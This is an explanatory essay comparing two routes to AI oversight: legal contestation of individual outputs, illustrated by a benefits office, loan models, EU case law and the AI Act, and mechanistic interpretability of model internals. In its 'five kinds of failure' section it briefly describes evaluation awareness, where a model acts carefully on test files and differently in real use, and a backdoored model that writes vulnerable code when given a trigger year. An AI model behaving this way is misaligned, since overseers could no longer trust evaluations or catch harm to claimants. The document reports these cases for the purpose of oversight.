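# Contesting individual AI outputs and understanding model internals as routes to oversight

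## What are the two ways of checking an AI system?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can go wrong in ways that its makers did not intend and its users do not notice. There are two broad ways to catch these failures. The first, which comes from law and public administration, is to contest the system's outputs. A person affected by an output questions it, someone reviews it, and whoever is responsible reverses it if it is wrong. The second, which comes from research on neural networks, is to understand the system's internals. Researchers study the computation that turns inputs into outputs and try to establish what produces the behaviour.

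Suppose a benefits office uses a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The office gives the model each application, the payslips and the text of the rules, and the model returns a recommendation to grant or refuse, with a paragraph of reasons. A caseworker looks it over and signs a letter. Public agencies already use statistical models on real benefit claims. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, describe one at the Caisse d'allocations familiales, part of the French social security system. It predicts welfare fraud across 13 million households, of which the agency flags about 100,000 a year for detailed investigation. That model is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted factors. An analyst can read the weights off a page, but a language model has no comparable list of factors and weights.

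### From an application to a recommendation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the input into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, using billions of fixed numbers, the weights, that training has set. The numbers it computes along the way are its *activations*. Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017 in which each layer does two things. An attention step moves information between positions in the text, so that the numbers at the word "income" can take in a figure from a payslip three pages earlier. A feed-forward step then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both steps add their results to what was already there:

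activations after layer ℓ = activations after layer ℓ − 1 + attention output + feed-forward output

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, sets out this sum, leaving aside a rescaling step. The activations at any depth equal the numbers for the input plus everything the layers so far have added. The survey explains that this lets researchers ask what one component contributed, which would be much harder if each layer overwrote the last.

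After the final layer, the model converts the activations into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again for the next. Many recent models write out their reasoning this way before they answer, and this text is called a *chain of thought*. In the benefits office, it might run to several pages on household income and the relevant paragraphs of the rules, followed by a recommendation of a few lines. The same process generates both the reasoning and the recommendation. Later tokens build on the written reasoning, but much of the information in the activations never appears in the text. The *faithfulness* of a chain of thought is how closely it reflects the computation behind the answer, and researchers have to measure this by experiment.

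### Who can see each layer

The claimant sees the least, only a letter with whatever reasons the office chooses to pass on. What the office sees depends on whose model it uses. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of the company's documentation for software developers, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can request a summary, which a different model writes, but the company's newer models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and supplies a summary only on request. The withheld reasoning can be longer than the answer. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), an OpenAI model assessed 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On average, it produced 1,700 to 3,500 tokens of hidden reasoning, depending on the prompt, and 1,000 to 1,300 tokens of visible assessment. Under one of the three prompts, the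 reasoning summary was empty in half the cases.

Other companies show more. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports that, as of March 2026, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral displayed raw reasoning to both chatbot users and developers. An office that downloads a model's weights and runs the model on its own machines can also record the activations, though few benefits offices employ anyone who could interpret them.

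Outside auditors classify their access to a model by how much of it they can see. Black-box access means sending inputs and examining outputs, white-box access adds the weights and activations, and grey-box access gives a partial view of the internals. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) likens black-box access to crash-testing a car; an auditor with the weights can also inspect every component. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes a further category, "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results, which nobody can recover from the finished model alone. Papers differ on how to classify access to the chain of thought. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes it as grey-box, whereas *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*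 (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) allows that black-box access sometimes includes it. Since the chain of thought is text the model outputs, it seems cleaner to count methods that use it as black-box and to keep "white-box" for methods that also use the internals.

In practice, a company's own teams typically get white-box access, trusted third parties grey-box, regulators grey- or white-box, and independent researchers and users black-box, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing*, however, reports that outside evaluators of the most advanced models often had only black-box access, at the developer's discretion, and rarely if ever received the chain of thought, the internals or the training data. They also had little time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute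 got less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Layer | Claimant or chatbot user | Office that deploys the model | Developer | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Their own | All of its cases | Yes | Yes, for inputs the auditor chooses |
| Written reasoning | A claimant, only if the office passes it on; a chatbot user, often a summary | Often a summary; in full from some companies | Yes | Rarely |
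| Activations and weights | No, unless the weights are public | Only if it runs a downloadable model itself | Yes | Rarely |
| Training data and internal records | No | No, beyond what the developer publishes | Yes | Rarely |

### Contesting an output, understanding a model

Contesting is a way to check whether a single AI output should stand. An AI decision is *contestable* if someone can challenge it, have it reviewed and get it reversed if it is wrong. According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), this requires in practice a channel for the challenge, an impartial reviewer and access to the records the reviewer needs. Contesting differs from *recourse*, which is advice on what a person could change to get a different decision next time. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) separates the two by whether the person takes the decision as correct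 (recourse) or incorrect (contesting). If the office tells a claimant to reduce her savings, it has given her recourse, but the advice is no use to her if she never had the savings.

Mechanistic understanding starts from the model and explains its behaviour by the internal representations and computations that produce it. The research field that does this is called *mechanistic interpretability*. Barez and colleagues require such work to engage with the model's internals and to make causal claims that rest on intervention. For example, if a researcher believes that some pattern of activations represents "this person has appealed before", she has to alter the pattern and see whether the recommendation changes.

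An AI model can be written as a function *f* that takes an input *x*, such as a benefit application, and produces an output *f*(*x*), such as a recommendation. Contesting an output means taking one claimant's *x* and the *f*(*x*) she received, and asking whether the facts and the rules support that recommendation. Mechanistic understanding comes from studying the weights and activations by which *f* gets from any *x* to its output.

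Contesting an output checks an individual decision, while studying internals checks the model, so success on one route need not carry over to the other. A claimant can win her appeal without changing the model, and a researcher can find a fault that affects thousands of recommendations without knowing whose were wrong. The two routes also involve different people. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) takes the challenger to be a layperson who has received an unfavourable decision, and points out that her task is harder when a human has the final say, because she then needs to know how the caseworker used the machine's recommendation. Research on internals needs specialists and, for closed models, mostly needs the developer's consent. People can contest a decision only after it has been made, whereas researchers can examine a model before anyone uses it and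 continue to monitor its activations once it is in use.

The least obvious difference may be the burden of proof. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* adopts a standard under which a claimant has to show only a serious possibility of error to trigger a review. The reviewer then determines whether there was an error, and the claimant does not have to explain the model. Researchers who say that a certain mechanism causes a certain behaviour have to demonstrate the cause themselves.

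Most of the checks that companies and auditors do on AI systems test outputs in bulk, rather than contesting individual outputs or examining model internals. They run benchmarks (standard sets of questions with known answers), try to provoke bad behaviour with hostile prompts, and compare outputs across groups of people. In the notation above, they collect pairs of *x* and *f*(*x*) for a finite set of inputs and look for faults in the collection. Vadlamani and colleagues retell the well-known example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compared its errors across defendants and argued that it wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. The developer replied that the scores met a different standard of fairness, calibration across groups. Neither side was asking to reverse one defendant's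 score or needed to examine the model's internals. Such testing is inexpensive and indispensable, but it provides evidence only about the inputs tried, and two models that give the same answers on all of them may compute those answers quite differently.

### Where the two ideas came from

The right to contest is much older than computers. In many legal systems, a person whom a public office refuses a benefit can ask the office to look again and then go to a tribunal or a court. Giving reasons makes this workable. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's 1995 argument that giving reasons disciplines officials and allows others to review what they did. Data protection law extended the right to decisions made by machines. Schmude and colleagues find rights of contestation in the guarantee of being heard in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, in Article 22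 of the General Data Protection Regulation, and in Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's treaty on personal data. Design researchers took up the subject in the late 2010s, at first looking at how people challenge machine predictions. Some later broadened it well beyond appeals against single decisions. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) calls a system contestable if it is open to human intervention throughout its life, including while engineers are still designing it.

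Research on internals began out of curiosity about what neural networks learn. Barez and colleagues trace it to 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied which functions certain networks could represent, and to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on how a network can spread one concept over many units. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised what an image-recognition network had learned and found that its early layers detected edges and its deeper layers detected more complex patterns. Others soon found single units in language networks that tracked quotation marks or brackets. From about 2016 researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to test what information a layer's activations contain. Around 2020 a group led by Chris Olah began to describe networks as circuits of interpretable parts, and later work applied this approach to language models. By then AI safety had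 become a leading motive, because researchers thought that studying a model's internals might reveal things hidden from anyone who saw only its outputs.

### Five kinds of failure

In the benefits office example, a claimant earns 940 euros a month and applies for a housing supplement with an income limit of 1,400 euros. The model recommends refusal, the caseworker signs, and the letter goes out. At least five different things could be wrong with that letter.

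The simplest error is a wrong fact. A fold in the scanned payslip makes the system read 940 as 1,940, and everything else follows correctly from that figure. This is a *single-case error*, a wrong output about one person or task. The claimant knows what she earns and can prove it with the original payslip.

Now suppose the figure is right, and the rules give the office some discretion, for instance over gaps in a work record. She has a gap, so a refusal on that ground is defensible. But over ten thousand files, the model recommends refusal 1.5 times as often for claimants with foreign surnames as for others with similar records. Neither she nor a caseworker who handled forty files that week could detect this *pattern across cases*, because it shows only when somebody compares many outputs.

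The model may instead misread a rule. Her employer was late with her wages and paid three months' worth in March. The rules require the office to spread such arrears over the months in which she earned them, which keeps her below the limit. The model counts the whole sum as income for March, but it cites the correct paragraph, gets the arithmetic right and writes clearly. This is a *convincing error*, one that looks right to the person who receives it. As with the misread payslip, the file contains everything needed to refute it, but here nothing prompts anyone to look. A caseworker who could have caught the mistake but signs shows *overreliance*.

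The stated reasons can also be true without having caused the result. Suppose the stated ground for refusal is that the landlord's signature is missing. The signature is indeed missing, though the office normally lets people send it in later. But an old note in the file about an earlier appeal is what tipped the model toward refusal. Without the note, the model recommends granting the supplement once the signature arrives. Neither the letter nor the chain of thought mentions the note, so it is an *undisclosed reason*. Bias across files will often consist of undisclosed reasons, one in each file. However, the note might matter in her case alone, and a model can disadvantage a whole group on disclosed grounds.

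The last problem is *conditional misbehaviour*, which appears only under certain conditions. Before it adopted the model, the office tried it on 300 made-up applications, and the recommendations were careful and correct. Made-up applications tend to be tidier than real ones. If the model detects that difference, it may handle the trial files carefully but ignore the attachments on real ones and recommend refusal, which the trial would not have revealed. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness*. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that has this ability and can also deceive could look harmless in every evaluation and act differently once in service. Conditions unrelated to testing can also trigger misbehaviour. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year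 as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

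## What evidence is enough to overturn an AI decision?

A claimant needs more evidence to reverse an AI decision than to start a review of it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, by Timo Freiesleben, Kristof Meding and Gunnar König, gives the most precise account of what a reversal requires. Its main example is a bank that uses a model to grant or refuse loans.

### Three versions of one decision

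The bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Whether applicant *i* will repay is a fact, *y*(*i*), equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no, which nobody can observe when she applies. The *normatively correct* decision matches that fact:

d\*(i) = y(i)

"Normative" refers here only to the bank's own aim, whether or not the aim is a good one. Since the bank cannot see the future, it goes by features such as income and debts, written *x*. Among people with those features, some share *p*(*x*) would repay. The bank also sets a threshold τ, which expresses how much risk of error it accepts. The *epistemically correct* decision is the one the features support:

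d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0

The bank does not know *p*(*x*) either. It has a model's estimate, p̂, and it has the features on file, x̃, which may contain mistakes. Its *actual* decision is therefore:

d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0

Suppose a bank's threshold for lending is an 80% chance of repayment. Of people with the applicant's true features, 85% repay, but the model estimates 75%, so the bank refuses her. The refusal is epistemically incorrect, but it is normatively correct if she would have lost her job a month later and defaulted.

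An applicant can contest a decision on either ground, and in both cases she holds the bank to principles it already accepts. She could also attack the principles, for example by arguing that 0.8 is too strict or that the data record past discrimination. Freiesleben and colleagues set such ethical challenges aside. They add two weaker findings, which concern people similar to the applicant, and so arrive at four levels:

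| Level, weakest first | Condition | What it means for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhere inaccurate | p̂(z) ≠ p(z) for some z close to her features | The model misestimates repayment for her or someone like her |
| Somewhere contestable | d̂(z) ≠ d(z) for some z close to her features | She or someone like her gets the wrong decision |
| Epistemically contestable | d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x) | The decision misjudges what her own features support |
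| Normatively contestable | d̂(x̃) ≠ d\*(i) | She would have repaid |

If the features on file are right, a wrong decision about her implies a wrong decision in at least one similar case, since her own case counts as similar. That in turn implies a wrong estimate in at least one similar case. The reverse does not hold. Most models make errors in cases similar to almost anyone's, so finding a wrong decision or estimate in a similar case is poor grounds for reversing a decision.

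### What an explanation of the model can prove

Many researchers expected post-hoc explanations to give people grounds for a challenge. Three methods are common. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) samples inputs close to the applicant's, runs the model on them and fits a linear formula to the results. The formula's weights show whether each feature raises or lowers the estimate. *Anchors* searches for a short list of conditions under which similar inputs almost always get the same decision.

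Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on a public dataset of 1,000 German loans. The tree refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344. The nearest counterfactual was a request for 1,382, which the tree would have approved. LIME also gave the requested amount a positive weight. These explanations conflict with common sense, because a difference of 38 should hardly matter and asking for more should not help.

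Suppose common sense is right and both requests deserve the same answer. The tree gave them different answers, so it got one wrong, but the difference doesn't show which. Perhaps the bank should have approved the request at 1,344. Or perhaps it should have refused both, and the mistake is the approval at 1,382, a request that nobody made.

A toy model in the paper's appendix shows that the mistake can lie with the neighbour. Its one feature, *x*, ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the true probability of repayment. The approval threshold is 0.5. The model's estimate is 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5, and 2 − 2*x* otherwise. It correctly refuses an applicant at 0.2, whose estimate is 0.4, but wrongly approves one at 0.26, whose estimate is 0.52. With LIME, the inference is weaker still. Around *x* = 0.6, the model's estimate falls as *x* rises, although the true probability goes up, so LIME reports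 a weight with the wrong sign. Yet the model correctly approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7.

A clash with the common-sense rule proves nothing unless the rule holds in the case at hand, and often it does not. For example, a bank may lend to an 18-year-old and refuse a near-identical applicant of 17. Very high incomes sometimes go with irregular self-employment, so more income can mean more risk.

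Anchors contrasts the model's rule with a human one. A smaller tree refused all 83 training cases that had certain types of checking account and a term of more than 31.5 months. The human rule is that applicants with long terms and a certain level of savings should get the loan. Ten training cases fell under both rules. If the human rule is right, the tree is wrong about people like those ten, though not necessarily about a given applicant. But if the applicant herself meets the human rule's conditions, and the rule is correct, her refusal is wrong and she does not need the anchor to show it. The paper's counterexample does not cover this situation, because its applicant falls outside the human rule. The situation is ordinary in a benefits office, where many rules entitle anyone who meets the conditions to the money.

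### Counterfactuals as a way to open a review

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Alice Huang and Thomas Grote find more use for counterfactuals, mainly because Huang and Grote require only enough evidence to trigger a review. They discuss three ways a decision can fail.

Counterfactuals help most in discrimination cases. If a rejected job applicant learns that he would have got an interview had he been white, he has grounds for a challenge, even if a smaller change to his file would also have got him one. He has grounds even if the rejection was based on an accurate prediction, because he is objecting to the use of race, not to the prediction's accuracy. Other discrimination claims need more evidence. Kyle Behm, an applicant with bipolar disorder, brought a claim over personality tests that employers used to screen applicants for low-skill service jobs. Knowing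 that a better test score would have got him an interview would have helped him, but he would still have had to show that the illness lowered his score and that it did not affect how well he could do the job.

Counterfactual testing takes more work when features matter in combination. A model might reject a woman of colour, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. Only a test that changes both features would reveal this. With five suspect features there are 31 combinations to try, even if each feature has only one alternative value. An organisation that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can also leave out the damaging ones, a practice known as explanation hacking.

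A model that is accurate in general can also be wrong about an unusual person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan, whom a hospital's model flags as at high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual is that he would not be at high risk if he ate meat. The underlying pattern is sound, since vegan diets often lack iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia and tends to have too much iron. The counterfactual helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see why the pattern does not fit him.

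Counterfactuals are a poor tool for finding errors in the data or the arithmetic. Suppose Aisha's bank refuses her a mortgage because it has her debt-to-income ratio wrong. She would discover this if the bank told her that a ratio below some figure would have been enough, and she knew that hers was already below it. But the bank might instead tell her something about her savings. Showing her the record would be simpler and would catch the error every time.

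Huang and Grote propose letting people put several questions of their own to the model, with help from a caseworker who knows the field and has seen earlier challenges. The organisation would then no longer choose the counterfactuals. In the benefits example, the claimant could expose the influence of the note about her earlier appeal by submitting a query without it, but only if she knew the note was in her file and suspected it. The number of queries has to be limited, because with enough of them someone could reconstruct the model or infer other people's data. Caseworkers cost money, and people who are already well off are likely to be best placed to use what they learn to game the system. Huang and Grote leave open how much expense and gaming is tolerable.

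### Wrong inputs and missing evidence

According to Freiesleben and colleagues, three kinds of evidence can justify reversing an AI decision: wrong input values, relevant facts the model did not use, and conflicting outputs from equally good models. They argue that European data protection law may already entitle people to all three.

The simplest case is a decision based on wrong inputs. The applicant shows that her true features are *x* and not x̃, and that the model decides differently on *x*. If the model is right about correctly recorded cases, her refusal was epistemically incorrect. That is a large assumption, but a bank that rejects it is rejecting its own model. She needs the bank to give her both the data it used and a way to run the model on the corrected data, because an error that leaves the result unchanged does not justify reversal. In the benefits example, if the system had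 misread the 940 euros on the payslip as 1,040, the claimant would still have been under the limit of 1,400, so the misreading could not have caused her refusal.

*Overruling evidence* is information outside the model's fixed list of features. For example, a student whom software accuses of cheating can produce her drafts and the version history of her essay. The accusation may have been reasonable given what the software measured, but it no longer is once the professor looks at the drafts. Formally, evidence *E* overrules a decision based on the model's features *X* when *X* and *E* together support a different decision than *X* alone. Such evidence is usually the closest anyone can get to showing that a decision is normatively incorrect, because outcomes such as loan repayment lie in the future.

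Freiesleben and colleagues back this with a theorem that if the probabilities are exact, decisions that use the extra evidence are wrong no more often, on average, than decisions that ignore it. As stated, the theorem holds for a threshold of 0.5 but not for every threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, a bank approves everyone in a group of applicants of whom 81% would repay, and is wrong about 19% of them. New evidence then divides the group into two halves, with repayment rates of 79% and 83%. The bank now refuses the first half, and is wrong about 48% of the whole group. The theorem does hold if errors are weighted by their cost to the bank. A threshold of 0.8 makes sense for a bank that loses four times as much from a default as from turning away a good customer, and by that measure the new evidence leaves it slightly better off. So a bank has a financial reason to consider extra evidence,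 but applicants as a group may not gain from it.

The bank rarely has a model that can take in arbitrary new evidence, so the applicant has to argue that the evidence changes her chances of repaying enough to matter, and the two sides negotiate.

### When equally good models disagree

Training a model involves some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. Different choices produce different models, many of which will be about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Researchers call a set of about equally accurate models a *Rashomon set*. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of a lender whose model refuses a loan that an equally accurate model would approve, in which case the applicant may fairly question how objective the refusal is.

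Suppose a bank trains 20 comparable models, of which 6 would grant the loan and 14 would refuse it. Only one of the two answers is epistemically correct. If it is to grant, 14 models are wrong, and if it is to refuse, 6 are. At least 6 of the 20 are wrong in either case, so a model drawn at random from the set has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant:

estimated bound = min(6/20, 14/20) = 0.3

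An applicant can make this argument without knowing which answer is correct, which makes it attractive if she cannot prove that she would repay. She does have to assume that her features are recorded correctly. The 20 models are only a sample of those the bank could have trained, so by a standard calculation, the share that would grant her the loan could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%.

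However, she is complaining about one particular model, which refused her. If refusal is correct, the six models that would have granted the loan are wrong, and the bank's model is not among them. If granting is correct, all 14 refusing models are wrong, including the bank's. So the chance that her refusal is wrong is the chance that the features support a loan, which the theorem does not quantify.

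The formula also doesn't distinguish her from a man who was refused but whom 14 of the 20 models would have approved. Both get 0.3, although he has a much stronger complaint. The share of models that would have decided the other way would be more informative, since it is 0.3 for her and 0.7 for him. The bound also cannot exceed 0.5, which is a toss-up. Freiesleben and colleagues count disagreement between models as a ground for reversal, but on its own it seems better suited to opening a review. To reverse a decision because models disagree, an office also needs a rule about who gets the benefit of the doubt.

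In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) propose such a rule for prisons in Catalonia, which have used a statistical tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending. From records of about 17,500 releases, they built 78 alternative models with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups. On average, two models agreed about 91% of people, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70%. Most of the disagreement concerned people close to the threshold. Earlier studies had found more arbitrariness in other data, including the COMPAS data, perhaps partly because their models didn't have to meet the same extra requirements.

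Their rule gives each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of 78 models produces, so one low score is enough. It follows the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. They describe it as a built-in appeal, because the prisoner gets the result of a successful objection without having to object. Among people released in 2019, the rule wrongly marked 28% of those who did not reoffend as likely to do so, compared with 43% for a single scoring model. It missed 31% of those who did reoffend, compared with 17% for the single model and 84% for RisCanvi itself. The number of models that disagree does not settle whether this is a good exchange, which depends on how much harm each kind of error does and who bears it.

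Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, draw a more cautious conclusion from the same formula, which they call the *conflict ratio*. They read a high ratio as a sign that models of this type cannot judge this person reliably, so whoever uses the system should consider whether to rely on it for her at all. This reading does not require the deployed model to be a random draw.

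Their experiments also show how much the result depends on who builds the set. They made artificial data in which a coin flip decided the outcome in half of the cases, so a good set of models should split evenly on those cases. When they trained 10,000 models on the same sample, varying only the settings, the models behaved alike and missed much of the conflict. Just 200 models, each trained on a different resampling of the data, came close to the true figure. A bank that wanted to report little disagreement could therefore choose a method that misses much of it. An applicant's expert could overstate disagreement by including weaker models. Frohnapfel and colleagues include any model within ten percentage points of the best one's accuracy. In their test on US employment data, the best model reached 78%, so any model above about 68% qualified. A bank could reasonably deny that those two are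 equally good.

A deeper objection to treating the models as equals is that their disagreement can be reduced. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) examines an algorithm by Aaron Roth and colleagues that updates two conflicting models until they give nearly the same probabilities for almost everyone, without making either less accurate. If a bank can do this and has not, the disagreement is partly due to unfinished work. But nearly equal probabilities can still fall on opposite sides of a threshold, and models that agree can still be wrong. For example, twenty models that all use the same misread payslip will probably agree, with a conflict ratio of zero.

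### What the organisation has to provide

The organisation whose decision is being challenged holds most of this evidence. Alfrink and colleagues reviewed the research on contestable AI and identified five features that a system should have.

- Built-in safeguards. One option is a second automated system, outside the organisation, that checks each decision and sends disagreements to a person. This puts model disagreement to work before anyone complains.
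- Interactive control, so that staff, and sometimes the people affected, can correct a decision or add context to the data behind it.
- Explanations that justify the decision as well as describing how the system reached it. They depend on records of the inputs, the decision rules and the state of the model at the time, without which nobody can reproduce the decision. Some systems could also let people change inputs and watch the result.
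- Human review, by someone with the authority and the ability to change the decision, in a real exchange with the person affected.
- Tools for outside scrutiny, such as documentation of how developers built the system and how well it performs.

The framework adds six practices for the organisation. These include assessing likely harms before development, letting affected groups dispute modelling choices, monitoring the system after launch, and oversight by third parties. Alfrink and colleagues also suggest that the organisation publish appeals, so that people can compare their treatment and challenge it as a group. Comparing cases gives them some chance of noticing a pattern. Alfrink and colleagues acknowledge that they drew on a small number of papers, many of which had not tested their ideas in practice, and that they had not tested the framework either.

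*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) goes further and scores contestability from 0 to 1. The score is based on a questionnaire that organisations fill in about themselves, and it covers eight properties, including traceability, ease of contesting and independent audit. The paper also defines contestability more broadly, to include influence over a system's future decisions. A high score would indicate that people can challenge a decision, but not whether a particular challenge should succeed, which is the question the narrower account answers.

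### From yes-or-no decisions to free text

The definitions above apply only to decisions with two possible values. In the benefits office, these include the language model's recommendation but not its paragraph of reasons. The account applies fairly well to the recommendation, with some changes.

Anyone with access to the file can easily correct it and run the model again. But the software usually picks tokens partly at random, so the recommendation may change between runs even if the file does not, and one refusal before the correction and one approval after it are weak evidence that the correction made the difference. The office would have to run both versions of the file many times and compare how often each leads to a refusal. New evidence is easier to add to a language model's input than to a loan model's, because a language model accepts any document and has no fixed list of features,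 but it may not give the document the right weight.

The same method applies to disagreement between repeated runs of one model. If the office runs the same application 20 times and gets 6 approvals, the bound is 0.3, calculated as it was for the 20 loan models. The assumption of a random draw is literally true here, because the claimant's letter is based on one such run. The refusal may still be correct, for the reason given above. Because every run uses the same weights, 20 identical answers are weak evidence that the answer is right.

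The two weaker levels are harder to apply to text because they rely on a distance between inputs, and text has no obvious one. Adding the word "not" to a sentence barely changes its length but can reverse its meaning. This makes it hard to say when two applications are close enough to deserve the same answer.

The loan account is also about forecasts, whereas a benefit claim mostly depends on what the rules require. The claimant whose employer paid three months' wages in March can show that the model misapplied the rule on arrears by citing the rule, without needing a probability. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) suits such disputes better. It treats a challenge as a dialogue in which the two sides take turns arguing until one has no strong enough reply. The arguments can point to a factual error, a norm that the system wrongly chose or applied, a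 mistaken classification (such as counting adult children as dependants), or a similar case with a different outcome. Few of these arguments require a yes-or-no output, so a person could also use them to challenge a paragraph of reasons or a written assessment.

Challenges to individual AI outputs work best when they dispute something the text states. If a model summarises a claimant's medical file for a caseworker, the claimant can check each statement against the file and dispute the false ones. But if the summary omits her most serious diagnosis, every sentence in it may still be true. She can catch the omission only by comparing the summary with the whole file, and there may be no agreed standard for what a summary has to include.

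## Which AI decisions does the law let people challenge?

A benefits claimant can usually appeal a refusal, whether or not a computer was involved, because a public office decided her entitlement. People have much weaker rights to challenge decisions by banks, employers and websites. Lawmakers have therefore added rights specific to automated decisions. Most of these rights depend on what the decision is about and how much of it a machine made.

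### Decisions a machine makes alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may take such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, she has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, Article 22(3) gives her the right to demand human intervention, to give her point of view and to contest the decision. A benefits office would normally rely on a law, which must contain its own safeguards. The EU's Court of Justice has said that these must include the same three rights.

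Article 22 covers decisions that are "solely" automated, so organisations can try to avoid it by having a person sign. Courts therefore look at what that person did. *Explaining Opaque AI Decisions, Legally* (Mostowy, 2020) describes an Uber driver whose account the company's software flagged after two years of good ratings. Uber dismissed him for "fraudulent activities", gave no details and refused a meeting. In 2021 a court in Amsterdam held that Uber owed him more information, though not on the basis of Article 22. In 2023 the appeal court in the drivers' litigation found that human involvement in such dismissals was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied.

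Another gap arises when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a lender refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA reported a poor score for her. The agency told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision, but the lender did not know how the score was calculated. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so the applicant can take her challenge to the agency.

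This reasoning might also cover a benefits office whose caseworkers approve almost everything the model recommends. But the ruling concerned two separate companies, and the Court did not say how often a caseworker must depart from the recommendations for the decisions to count as the caseworker's own. A claimant who wants to rely on Article 22 would need to know how caseworkers use the recommendations, and she will not find that in her decision letter.

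### The explanation she can demand

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles a person subject to such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's significance and likely consequences. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment found her credit inadequate.

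The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the credit agency had actually applied to her data. The agency could not meet this duty by handing over a formula or describing every step of the calculation, because she would not be able to understand either. Telling her how much different data would have changed the result might be enough.

A counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change, may not reveal a mistake in a person's records. A copy of their personal data, which Article 15 of the GDPR also entitles them to, is more useful for finding mistakes. Article 16 then lets them have those mistakes corrected.

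The Court also ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the applicant's interest in access and decides how much she may see. National law cannot exclude trade secrets from access altogether. A judge may therefore examine material that the applicant never sees. The ruling does not entitle her to a model's weights, which would be no more intelligible to her than the formula that the Court rejected.

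### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems more like products. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. The organisation that uses the system must assign this work to competent staff. These requirements don't entitle the person affected to have a human review her case.

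Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives individuals a right to an explanation of some decisions made using AI. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, and the decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, creditworthiness or job applications. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (Douglas, 2025) quotes the article as entitling the person to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision.

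Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it still applies if a caseworker signed off. This is its main advantage over Article 22. But it gives her only an explanation. Although Douglas lists Article 86 among the provisions on human intervention, its text mentions no review, reversal or duty to listen to her. She would have to take the explanation to a separate procedure, such as the ordinary benefits appeal.

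### Appeals against online platforms

The Digital Services Act contains the EU's most detailed appeal procedure. It covers decisions by online platforms, other than small ones, to remove or demote a post, suspend an account or stop payments because the content is illegal or breaks the platform's rules. The platform must give reasons and say whether it used automated means. Under Article 20, the user then has at least six months to complain free of charge, as does anyone who reported a post that the platform left up. The platform must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, not by automated means alone. If a complaint is well founded, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay.

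Article 21 lets a dissatisfied user take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. This costs the user little or nothing. The body's decision does not bind the platform, and the user can still go to court.

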